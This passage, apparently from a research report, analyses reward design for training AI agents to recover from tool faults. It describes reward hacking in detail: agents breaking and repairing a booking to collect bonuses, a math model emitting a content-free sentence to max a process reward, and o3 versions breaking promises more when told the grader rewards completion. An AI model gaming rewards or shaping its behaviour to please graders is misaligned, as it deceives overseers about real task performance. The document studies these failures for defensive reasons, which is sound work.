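| What the trainer pays | Honest agent | Agent that breaks and repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Final success only | 0.50 | 0.40 |
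| Success plus all repair bonuses | 0.50 | 0.40 + 0.60 = 1.00 |
| Repair bonuses only in successful runs | 0.50 | 0.40 × 1.60 = 0.64 |
| Repair bonuses only in failed runs | 0.50 | 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.76 |
| Bonuses only for repairing injected faults | 0.50 | 0.40 |

With all the bonuses added, the cheating agent receives twice as much reward as the honest one. Giving the bonuses only after success, known as gating, reduces this advantage but doesn't remove it. The cheating agent receives more reward than the honest one once the bonuses exceed 0.10 without gating or 0.25 with it. If breaking and repairing lowered the success rate by only one percentage point, those limits would fall to 0.01 and 0.02. Gating raises the limit by dividing it by the cheating agent's success rate, so it helps least when that agent usually succeeds.

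The fourth row resembles a method from *ELLA* (2021) that subtracts the bonuses at the end of successful runs, so that success always earns the same total. This stops a successful agent from padding its run. But an agent that fails 60% of the time keeps the bonuses from its failed runs, and in this example it earns more than it would under gating.

Rewarding only repairs of injected faults removes the second agent's advantage, because it gets nothing for repairing damage it caused. When the trainer injects a fault, both agents can earn the same bonus for repairing it, and the honest agent stays 0.10 ahead. Su and colleagues' training also rewards only repairs of injected faults, since they insert the wrong calls themselves. Their three models gained between 2.0 and 4.5 points on the multi-turn part of the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard.

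An agent can still exploit the rule if it can influence how many faults it encounters. In *BENCH2ROBUST*, for example, faults hit calls at random, so an agent rewarded for every repair could make unnecessary calls to encounter more faults. The trainer can avoid this by choosing one fault before the run, rewarding its repair at most once, and basing the reward on the state of the booking service.

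### Making a break-and-repair cycle worthless

Potential-based shaping offers a more general solution. The trainer gives each state s a score Φ(s), called its potential, and pays the agent for changes in it:

bonus for moving from s to s' = γΦ(s') - Φ(s)

Suppose Φ is the share of three booking fields (seats held, fare stored and amount charged) that are correct, and the discount factor γ is 1. When all three are correct, Φ is 1. Reserving the seats twice lowers Φ to 2/3, so the agent loses 1/3. Cancelling the duplicate raises Φ back to 1, so the agent gains 1/3. The total reward for the cycle is 0, or about −0.02 if γ is 0.99.

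If a trainer rewarded increases and ignored decreases, the agent would get 1/3 per cycle, so three cycles would earn as much reward as the holiday. *ELLA* describes an early experiment in which an agent learning to ride a bicycle towards a goal circled it to keep collecting reward. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that with potential-based shaping, an agent can't gain reward from any loop that returns to the same state.

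Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that bonuses of this form leave the best way of behaving unchanged. To see why, add the bonuses over a whole run. With γ = 1, every intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, which leaves

total bonus = Φ(end) - Φ(start)

If the trainer sets the potential to zero after the last call, the total bonus is -Φ(start) for every run of the task. The honest agent and the cheating one get the same bonus, so the honest agent keeps its lead of 0.10. Without setting the potential to zero, an agent that leaves a tidy but incomplete booking would earn more than an agent that leaves an untidy one.

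This safety limits what the bonus can do. Ordinary GRPO gives each run a single score, and the bonus adds the same amount to every score, so the advantages don't change. If every run fails, there is still no update. The bonus can help only if the training algorithm gives individual steps different credit.

### When the guarantee fails

*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also shows that, without further assumptions about the task, any bonus that doesn't have this form may change which behaviour is best. A fixed bonus for each repair doesn't have this form. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* notes that even a one-time bonus for reaching a milestone can change which runs the agent prefers.

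Rewards produced by language models need particular care. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) lists Text2Reward and Eureka, two systems in which a language model designs the reward, as outside the guarantee. It also warns that, in systems that do use potentials, the bonuses no longer strictly follow the formula if more than about 1% of the model's scores are malformed or out of range.

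The potential Φ must also depend only on the state. A judge that reads the agent's log could score a repaired booking higher than one that was never broken, because the log contains a successful recovery. If Φ is 0.60 before the damage and 0.70 after the repair, the agent earns 0.10 per cycle even though the booking ends up unchanged. Computing Φ from the three fields in the booking service avoids this.

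A potential that depends on the agent's own behaviour causes a similar problem. For example, the promise scores described earlier estimate how likely the current agent is to succeed, so they change as the agent learns. The proof concerns the best possible behaviour under the total reward and doesn't guarantee that a particular training algorithm will find it. Group normalisation can also make a bonus harmful at individual steps even when its total is harmless.

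### Training on process rewards alone

The clearest evidence of gaming comes from mathematics. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO on problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. The only reward was a process reward model's score, and they tracked final-answer accuracy separately.

The experiment used two process reward models. With Skywork, which estimates the chance of success, the score rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8 while accuracy peaked at 3% to 4%. With a model from the Qwen family, which looks for the first error, the score reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero. In the second run, the trained model answered every problem with one sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step, which included no mathematics and therefore no errors.

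Tiwari and colleagues tested what had raised the Skywork score by rewording the trained model's solutions without changing their mathematical content. On new problems, training had raised the average score from 0.246 to 0.641, and rewording lowered it to 0.472. Wording therefore accounted for about 43% of the gain.

These problems are very hard for such a small model, so accuracy had little room to fall. The experiment shows that training can raise a process score without improving the answers, but it doesn't show how much the same reward would harm an agent that already succeeds half the time. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, a survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), also finds that rewards for final results can work better than process reward models in this kind of training, and attributes the gaming to noisy step scores.

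Some of this could also apply to recovery bonuses. A judge that favors clear explanations may reward an agent for describing the timeout well, and one that checks only for errors may reward it for doing almost nothing. Even the best judges approve too many steps, so an agent in training has many mistakes to exploit.

### Why a smaller bonus may not help

A trainer worried that the agent will game the recovery bonus might shrink it until final success clearly matters more. Under group-normalised training, this doesn't work when every run in a group fails the task.

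Suppose all runs fail and run i collects λs(i) in bonuses, where λ is the size of the bonus and s(i) measures the behaviour it rewards. If the bonuses are the only difference between the runs, then

advantage = (λs(i) - λ × average s) / (λ × standard deviation of s) = (s(i) - average s) / standard deviation of s

When every run in a group fails, λ cancels out of the normalized advantages. If two of four failed runs collect a bonus of 0.1 and the others collect nothing, the advantages are +1, +1, -1 and -1, and they are the same if the bonus is 0.001. A single success among four runs with no bonuses gets an advantage of 1.73, so a negligible bonus can have an influence on training comparable to that of completing the task.

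Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, tested a step-level bonus in a study of 74 training runs and variants. The bonus rewarded agents for predicting what they would see next, not for recovering from faults. At each step, an agent earned 0.1 times the change in its prediction accuracy. The bonus could add at most 0.1 to a run's total reward, compared with 10 for completing a household task.

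All eleven runs that kept this bonus and ordinary normalisation collapsed. In the household tasks, the agents learned to stay where nothing unexpected happened, so they predicted perfectly but completed no tasks. Lowering λ from 0.1 to 0.03 or 0.01 made no difference. Wang normalised over all the steps in a group instead of over whole runs, which let the advantages grow to between about 5 and 9.

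These are the results for the 4-billion-parameter agent on household tasks:

| Training | Success |
|---|---|
| No bonus, ordinary normalisation | 49.5% |
| Bonus, ordinary normalisation | 1.0% |
| Bonus, groups in which every run failed left out | 39.6% |
| Bonus, no division by the standard deviation | 51.6% |
| No bonus, no division by the standard deviation | 52.6% |

Removing the division prevented the collapse, because a bonus of 0.1 then stayed at about 0.1. But the agent did just as well without the bonus, so the prediction reward had no measurable benefit. Most of these results come from single training runs with a standard error of about 3.4 points, so the difference between the last two rows could easily be noise.

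Acting late did not help. Wang gradually reduced the bonus to zero, but the agent began to fail while the bonus was still 0.068 and never recovered. Restoring the safer normalisation after a collapse also failed. Removing the bonus early, while performance was still rising, left the agent at 40.1%.

The cancellation applies to recovery bonuses too, since the algebra doesn't depend on what the bonus rewards. Whether the agent would collapse depends on how easily it can exploit the bonus. When Wang replaced the prediction bonus with random noise of the same variance, which no agent could exploit, success fell to 23.4% but didn't get stuck at zero. An agent can easily break and repair a booking repeatedly, so a flat repair bonus looks more like the prediction bonus than like noise.

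This complicates the earlier argument for step-level evidence, which was strongest for solvable faults that the agent never overcomes. Every run fails under those faults, so even a tiny bonus decides the whole update. Setting a minimum divisor reduces the problem. For example, Fan, Zheng and colleagues never divided by less than 0.1 when calculating step credits.

### Gating and minimum-step credit

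Gating removes the bonus from failed runs, so the bonus can't dominate a group in which every run fails. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) recommends gating when a model starts to exploit a reward with several parts, and mentions a training run whose reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

But gating moves the cancellation of λ to groups where every run succeeds. Each run earns 1 plus its bonus. Subtracting the average removes the 1, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels λ as before. An agent that has mastered a fault would still get a full-sized push towards breaking and repairing its booking. A trainer who uses gating should therefore also stop dividing by the standard deviation, or skip groups where every run has the same final result.

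*ScRPO* (2025) combines gating with errors from a stored pool. It collects the model's earlier wrong answers, asks the model to reflect and try again, and rewards the reflection only if the new answer is right. The mistake is already in the prompt, so making another one in the new attempt doesn't create an extra chance of reward.

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, instead change how step scores combine. Training algorithms usually add up the scores of later steps, so a long run of good-looking steps can outweigh a bad one. In their method, PURE, the worst step determines the value of the run:

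value at step t = lowest score from step t onwards, up to and including the worst step

value at step t = 0, after the worst step

Suppose reserving duplicate seats scores -1, and the four steps that find and cancel them score +1 each. The scores sum to +3, so an agent rewarded on the sum gains from causing the damage and then repairing it. Using the minimum step score as the reward keeps it at -1, however many good steps follow.

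In mathematics, summing the step scores made training collapse almost immediately. The model learned to write high-scoring introductory reasoning and leave out the solution. When credit was based on the lowest-scoring step instead, the model matched training on final answers in about 30% of the training steps. The best model also received checked final answers for 10% of its training problems and averaged 53.3% across five benchmarks.

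Minimum-step credit does less to prevent early stopping. Cheng and colleagues found that models sometimes answered in one step or none, so they changed the baseline used to compute advantages to discourage this. The run by Tiwari and colleagues that ended with a single empty sentence also used the lowest step score. In the booking task, an agent that quits after the timeout avoids any later negative score.

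The method also gives no credit for repairing an agent's own mistake, because the repair comes after the worst step. It is therefore better suited to preventing deliberate damage than to teaching agents to correct their own errors. Injected faults are less of a problem, because a reasonable call that times out scores 0 under AgentProcessBench's labelling rules, not -1.

| Remedy | Where researchers tried it | What it leaves open |
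|---|---|---|
| Pay bonuses only in successful runs | Search agents, correcting earlier answers | Large bonuses, and groups in which every run succeeds |
| Let the worst step set the value | Mathematics | Stopping early |
| Don't divide by the standard deviation | Household tasks with a prediction bonus | Bonuses large enough to outweigh lost successes |
| Pay only for errors the trainer supplies | Short tool-calling sequences | False reports, unless they carry a charge |

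None of these experiments rewarded agents for repairing injected faults during long tasks. A trainer who wants to try it should combine the last two remedies, keep the bonus small, and compare the agent with one trained on final success alone. The comparison should include runs without injected faults and count how often each agent damages a booking in them. A fault generator can also game the scoring by producing faults that lead to high-scoring repairs.

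### Learning what the grader wants

Even with a well-designed bonus, an agent may learn to recover only when it expects someone to score the recovery. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested for this kind of behaviour in versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents that described opposite preferences of the grader (the automatic process that scores the model), then compared how the copies behaved.

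One test made the model choose between keeping a promise and completing a coding task. A version from late in training broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described the grader as rewarding completion, and 9% of the time when they described it as rewarding honesty. For an earlier version, the rates were 40% and 24%. The grader's supposed preferences therefore influenced the model more later in training.

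The experiments did not involve broken tools, but a trainer could adapt the method by teaching one copy of the booking agent that the grader counts visible repairs and another that the grader checks only the finished booking. If the first copy announces and repairs more problems when both face the same faults, part of its recovery behaviour is aimed at the grader. Putting the same information in the prompt would be easier but less reliable because, as Højmark and colleagues point out, a capable model may recognise the test and do what it thinks the evaluator wants.

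## What happens when faults are chosen to maximise the score

A trainer can avoid most of these exploits by rewarding the agent only for final success and using the recovery score just to choose faults. But every score contains some error, so a trainer who picks the highest-scoring faults will tend to pick ones whose scores are too high. The problem gets worse when a fault generator learns to produce high-scoring faults.

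### The best of 200 scores is partly luck

Suppose all 200 candidate faults in the booking task are equally useful. The trainer scores each one by the share of runs in which the agent notices the problem but doesn't repair it, and the true share is 0.50 for every fault. With 16 short runs per fault, each measured share has a standard error of √(0.25/16), or 0.125.

If the errors are normally distributed, the largest of 200 lies on average about 2.75 standard errors above zero:

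expected error of the top score = 2.75 × 0.125 = 0.34

The top fault will therefore score about 0.84, although it is no better than the others. The 20 highest-scoring faults will score about 0.22 too high on average. The error grows as more faults are searched, and the highest-scoring of 10,000 equally useful faults would score more than 0.4 too high.

If the faults really do differ, choosing by score still helps, but less than it seems to. Suppose the true scores have a standard deviation of 0.10. Then

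real part of a fault's advantage = 0.10² / (0.10² + 0.125²) = 0.39

The top fault will score about 0.44 above the average, but only about 0.17 of that is real.

Faults with noisier scores are also more likely to rank highest. The missing-tool fault in Kraishan's trials fired in 71% of runs. At that rate, 16 planned runs give about 11 usable ones, which raises the standard error from 0.125 to 0.15. The trainer should therefore compare faults on equal numbers of usable runs.

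Fresh runs correct the overestimate because their errors are independent of the errors that put a fault at the top. At 12 calls per short run, running the top 20 faults another 16 times each takes 3,840 calls, a tenth of what the first ranking took. Rutherford and colleagues take the same precaution when testing agents in games. They run each agent ten times on each of 10,000 random solvable levels, then rerun it on the levels where it did worst before reporting a success rate. Without the second set of runs, bad luck in the first set would make the agent look weaker than it is.

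### Generators that earn reward for high scores

If a judge consistently misreads how agents respond to a particular fault, scoring the fault again on fresh runs won't remove the error. If the error inflates the score, a generator rewarded for high scores can learn to produce more faults of that kind.

The best evidence comes from programs that generate game levels for agents to practise on. Jiang (2023), in *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds*, points out that a generator rewarded when the agent fails can maximise its reward by producing only impossible levels. Rewarding it for regret, the gap between the agent's result and the best possible result, removes this incentive, because even a perfect agent fails an impossible level, so the regret there is zero.

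To estimate regret, *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020) proposed a method called PAIRED, which uses a second agent as the reference:

generator's reward = second agent's result - trained agent's result

Invented figures for the booking task show how much the choice of reward matters:

| Fault at call 5 | Success of trained agent, second agent | Reward for failure | Reward for the gap | Reward for noticing without repair |
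|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every search tool disappears | 0, 0 | **1.00** | 0 | **0.95** |
| One search tool disappears, another works | 0.25, 0.55 | 0.75 | **0.30** | 0.55 |
| Search returns a harmless extra field | 0.60, 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |

Only maximising the gap favours faults that the agent could learn to overcome. In the 2020 experiments, agents trained with PAIRED did better in difficult new environments than agents trained in random environments or against a generator rewarded when the agent failed.

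A generator can exploit the gap too. In simulated car racing, Jiang found that PAIRED often produced simple tracks that happened to suit the second agent. Choosing the hardest tracks from a random supply gave results that looked more like human designs. This is a reason to rank faults from a fixed list before trying to train a generator, because a generator can search for faults that exploit weaknesses in the score, and a fixed list may not contain such faults.

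Even a crude score can work well if impossible levels are excluded. Rutherford and colleagues chose levels for a simulated robot by its failure rate, 1-p. When every candidate level was solvable, the agent matched one trained on high-learnability levels, both on its own worst levels and on hand-designed ones. When the candidates included unsolvable levels, the method performed poorly because it kept choosing them. A program can check whether a maze has a path to the goal, but a booking task has no such simple check, so the trainer needs a reference run that completes the task under the fault.

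A solvable fault can still be harmless, like the wrong aircraft type that ranked first on repair variance. Replacing success with repair in the PAIRED formula wouldn't exclude such faults, because a second agent might correct more aircraft types without booking more holidays.

A generator could also find faults that confuse the judge. Suppose the flight search returns correct flights with an added remark that "some fares may have changed". Some agents repeat the remark to the family, and the judge counts this as noticing a problem. If this happens in half the runs, the variance of noticing reaches its maximum of 0.25, even though the search results were correct.

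A judge that is accurate on average can still be unreliable on the highest-scoring faults. Kraishan's judge matched the hand labels in 85.9% of trials. If a judge with that accuracy were right only half the time on five of the 200 faults, its overall accuracy would fall by less than one percentage point, but those five faults could rank as the top five. The trainer should therefore hand-label some runs for the highest-scoring faults as well as for a random sample of faults.

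None of the systems described here rewards a fault generator for step-level signs of recovery. The evidence from games shows that generators exploit flawed rewards, but it doesn't show how quickly a generator of tool faults would do the same, or how much harm that would cause.

### Choosing faults can change what the agent learns

The choice of faults affects the agent even without a trained generator, because the agent can only learn from the faults it encounters. If the trainer favours faults where the agent's recovery is easy to see in its text, training will contain fewer silent faults.

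Suppose 160 of the 200 candidates are loud and 40 are silent, and agents report loud faults 91.3% of the time and silent faults 58.8% of the time, the average rates in Kraishan's trials. The trainer runs each fault 16 times and keeps the 20 that agents report most often. Agents will report about 37 of the loud faults in all 16 runs, more than enough to fill the 20 places. Each silent fault has only about a 1 in 5,000 chance of being reported in all 16, so the agent will almost certainly see no silent faults in training.

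Maximising the variance of noticing has the opposite effect. The variance is 0.24 for silent faults and 0.08 for loud ones, so this rule would fill the training set with silent faults. But the variance is zero for a silent error that the agent never notices, which may be the one the agent most needs to practise on. The trainer can avoid both problems by setting a quota for each kind of fault and using the score only to choose within a kind.

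The list of candidate faults may already contain too few silent ones. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of failures in the systems that serve language models, argues that engineers mostly find and fix bugs that cause error codes or crashes, because monitoring tools check for those. A silent failure returns a normal status code and passes every standard health check, so it rarely reaches an issue tracker. A trainer who collects faults from issue trackers or error logs should deliberately add faults that return wrong values.

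Choosing faults by score can also mislead the agent about how often a recovery action works. In the earlier retry example, where half of all timeouts were permanent, the first retry worked 25% of the time. If permanent timeouts score higher and come to make up 90% of the timeouts in training, the first retry works only 5% of the time, and the agent may learn not to retry. Jiang's thesis calls this kind of mismatch curriculum-induced covariate shift. To prevent it, the trainer can use the score to choose which tool fails and when, but decide at random whether the fault is permanent, using the rate expected in real use.

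### How current systems choose their training material

SENTINEL, by Wang and colleagues, updates its training tasks after every 12 batches. A language model reads a sample of failed and successful runs and lists the recurring mistakes. Another model then writes up to ten new tasks that target those mistakes. For example, if the agent often picks the wrong version of a product, the new tasks contain several similar products.

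For each task, the system first executes a sequence of tool calls, and the customer's request is written afterwards. This guarantees that a correct sequence exists, although a badly written request could still leave out something the agent needs. The model that writes the tasks earns no reward for them, so it has no incentive to make them look useful. The agent is rewarded for final success and penalised for problems such as repeated calls. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the system can miss rare situations because it can only target mistakes that the agent makes during training.

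In *Robust Tool Use via FISSION-GRPO*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) first train the agent normally and collect responses that contain a malformed or incorrect tool call. They add an error message after each one and let the agent try again several times from that point. They use the newest errors first, so that the practice matches the agent's current weaknesses.

Of these systems, this one comes closest to choosing training material by a step-level score. The score is harder to game than a judge's opinion because it compares the agent's call with a known correct one. But the training reward also depends on that comparison, along with format and length. Only the benchmarks test whether the agent finishes a whole task.

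Fission-GRPO also gives the agent an error message for every mistake. A separate model, which sees both the wrong call and the right one, writes the message to explain what went wrong. In a live booking service, a search for the wrong date would return flights for that date with no warning. An agent trained this way practises responding to error messages but gets no practice at noticing mistakes that no message reports.

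On the multi-turn part of the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, an 8-billion-parameter agent scored higher with specific error messages (46.75%) than with one generic message for every error (44.00%). Ordinary GRPO scored 42.75%. Most of the gain from the full method came from recovery after errors, which improved by 5.7 percentage points, while success without any error improved by 1.75.

NoisyAgent, the gradual noise schedule from Chen and colleagues described earlier, increases a type of noise once the gap in final success between clean and noisy runs becomes small. It doesn't rank individual faults. The noise includes misleading and incomplete results as well as explicit failures, so the agent also encounters silent faults.

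Because this rule uses final success, an agent can't influence it by appearing to recover. But the gap can also close because the agent does badly in both clean and noisy runs. If it succeeds in 10% of each, the gap is zero and the rule increases the noise. Requiring a minimum success rate on clean runs would prevent this. To keep the task solvable, Chen and colleagues leave the user's goal unchanged when they add noise to the user's behaviour, but they describe no equivalent check for tool noise.

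All three papers compare final results with those of a simpler method:

| System | Simpler method | Success with simpler method | Success with system |
|---|---|---|---|
| SENTINEL | Reinforcement learning on general tasks written in advance | 69.0% | 74.9% |
| Fission-GRPO | GRPO with the same number of updates | 41.75% | 46.75% |
| NoisyAgent | The same kinds of noise at a fixed difficulty | 20.00% | 21.50% |

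Wang and colleagues found the same result when they started SENTINEL from a stronger model already trained on demonstrations. Training on general tasks lowered the model's success rate from 74.3% to 68.1%, while SENTINEL raised it to 78.1%. This is good evidence for training on the agent's own mistakes, at least on the one retail benchmark they used. It doesn't show whether the choice of mistakes matters, because SENTINEL was compared with general tasks and not with a random selection of the agent's errors. The Fission-GRPO comparison has the same limitation.

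NoisyAgent comes closest to comparing selected faults with unselected ones, and it reports the smallest difference. Training without noise gave 16.00%. Fixed noise added 4 points, and selecting the noise added another 1.5, for a total gain of 5.5. The scores are consistent with 100 tasks run four times each, and with so few runs a 1.5-point difference could easily be chance.

A random-fault baseline could look like Agent-Reflex, in which Dong and colleagues inject faults at random, balance them across eight families of error, and keep a disturbed task only if they can verify that recovery is possible. Their agent scored 29.1 on a benchmark of noisy tasks, compared with 25.9 for NoisyAgent. This shows that training on random faults can work well when the trainer checks them first. But the agent also learned from demonstrations of recovery, so the result doesn't show that random faults are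 better than scheduled ones.

### A procedure for choosing faults safely

1. **Check each fault with two reference runs.** One run repairs the fault and should complete the task. The other ignores it and should fail. If the repairing run can't succeed, the fault may be impossible. If the run that ignores the fault succeeds, the fault is harmless.

A script is better for checking that a task is solvable than a stronger model, which may fail a solvable task by chance. The script must use only information that the agent could obtain. If two fares look equally plausible, a script that has the right one built in will always succeed, even though the agent can only guess. Swapping the two fares without changing the script exposes this problem.

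2. **Score the faults on one set of runs and confirm them on another.** The trainer ranks the faults within each kind, runs the chosen ones again, and uses only the new scores to judge the selection. Some of these runs should continue to the end, to check that the signal still predicts final success. People or a different judge should label a sample, because the original judge will repeat its own mistakes.

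3. **Reserve a share of training for random faults.** Rutherford and colleagues fill half of each batch with random levels by default. No experiment described here establishes the right share for tool faults, but a quarter of a 40,000-episode training run would give each of 200 faults about 50 episodes. This keeps silent and low-scoring faults in training, and shows whether any of them have become useful as the agent improves.

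4. **Train a second agent on random faults only.** Both agents should start from the same model and choose from the same list of checked faults. If only one list excludes impossible faults, the comparison will credit the ranking with a gain that may come from the solvability check.

5. **Compare final success on faults that neither agent met in training.** The test should report loud faults, silent faults and clean runs separately. It should not use the recovery score, since that is the measure in doubt.

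The two agents also need equal computing budgets. Scoring 200 faults and confirming 20 takes 42,240 calls, the same number as 704 complete bookings, so the random-fault agent should get 704 extra training episodes for each round of scoring. In two of their test environments, Rutherford and colleagues similarly gave their own method fewer training updates to offset the time it spent measuring levels.

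### When to drop the signal

The team should decide before training how large a gain would justify the extra work. If it chooses five percentage points, for example, it needs about 1,560 test episodes per agent to detect an improvement from 50% to 55%. The measured difference then has a margin of error of about 3.5 points.

| Gain over random faults | 95% interval | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | -2.5 to 4.5 | Drop the signal, since a gain of five points is unlikely |
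| 3 points | -0.5 to 6.5 | Repeat the training before deciding |
| 9 points | 5.5 to 12.5 | Keep the signal |

These intervals account only for random variation in the test episodes. Two training runs with the same method can also produce different agents, so the team should train several agents with each method and base the interval on the variation between them. Rutherford and colleagues used five or ten training runs per method, depending on the environment. That many runs would be expensive for language models, but the team could start with a smaller model.

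If an overall gain comes from loud faults while success under silent faults falls, the team should restore the silent faults and repeat the comparison before using the score again. It should drop the signal if recovery scores keep rising while final success on the held-out faults stays level. Training can then continue with random faults that have passed the two reference runs.
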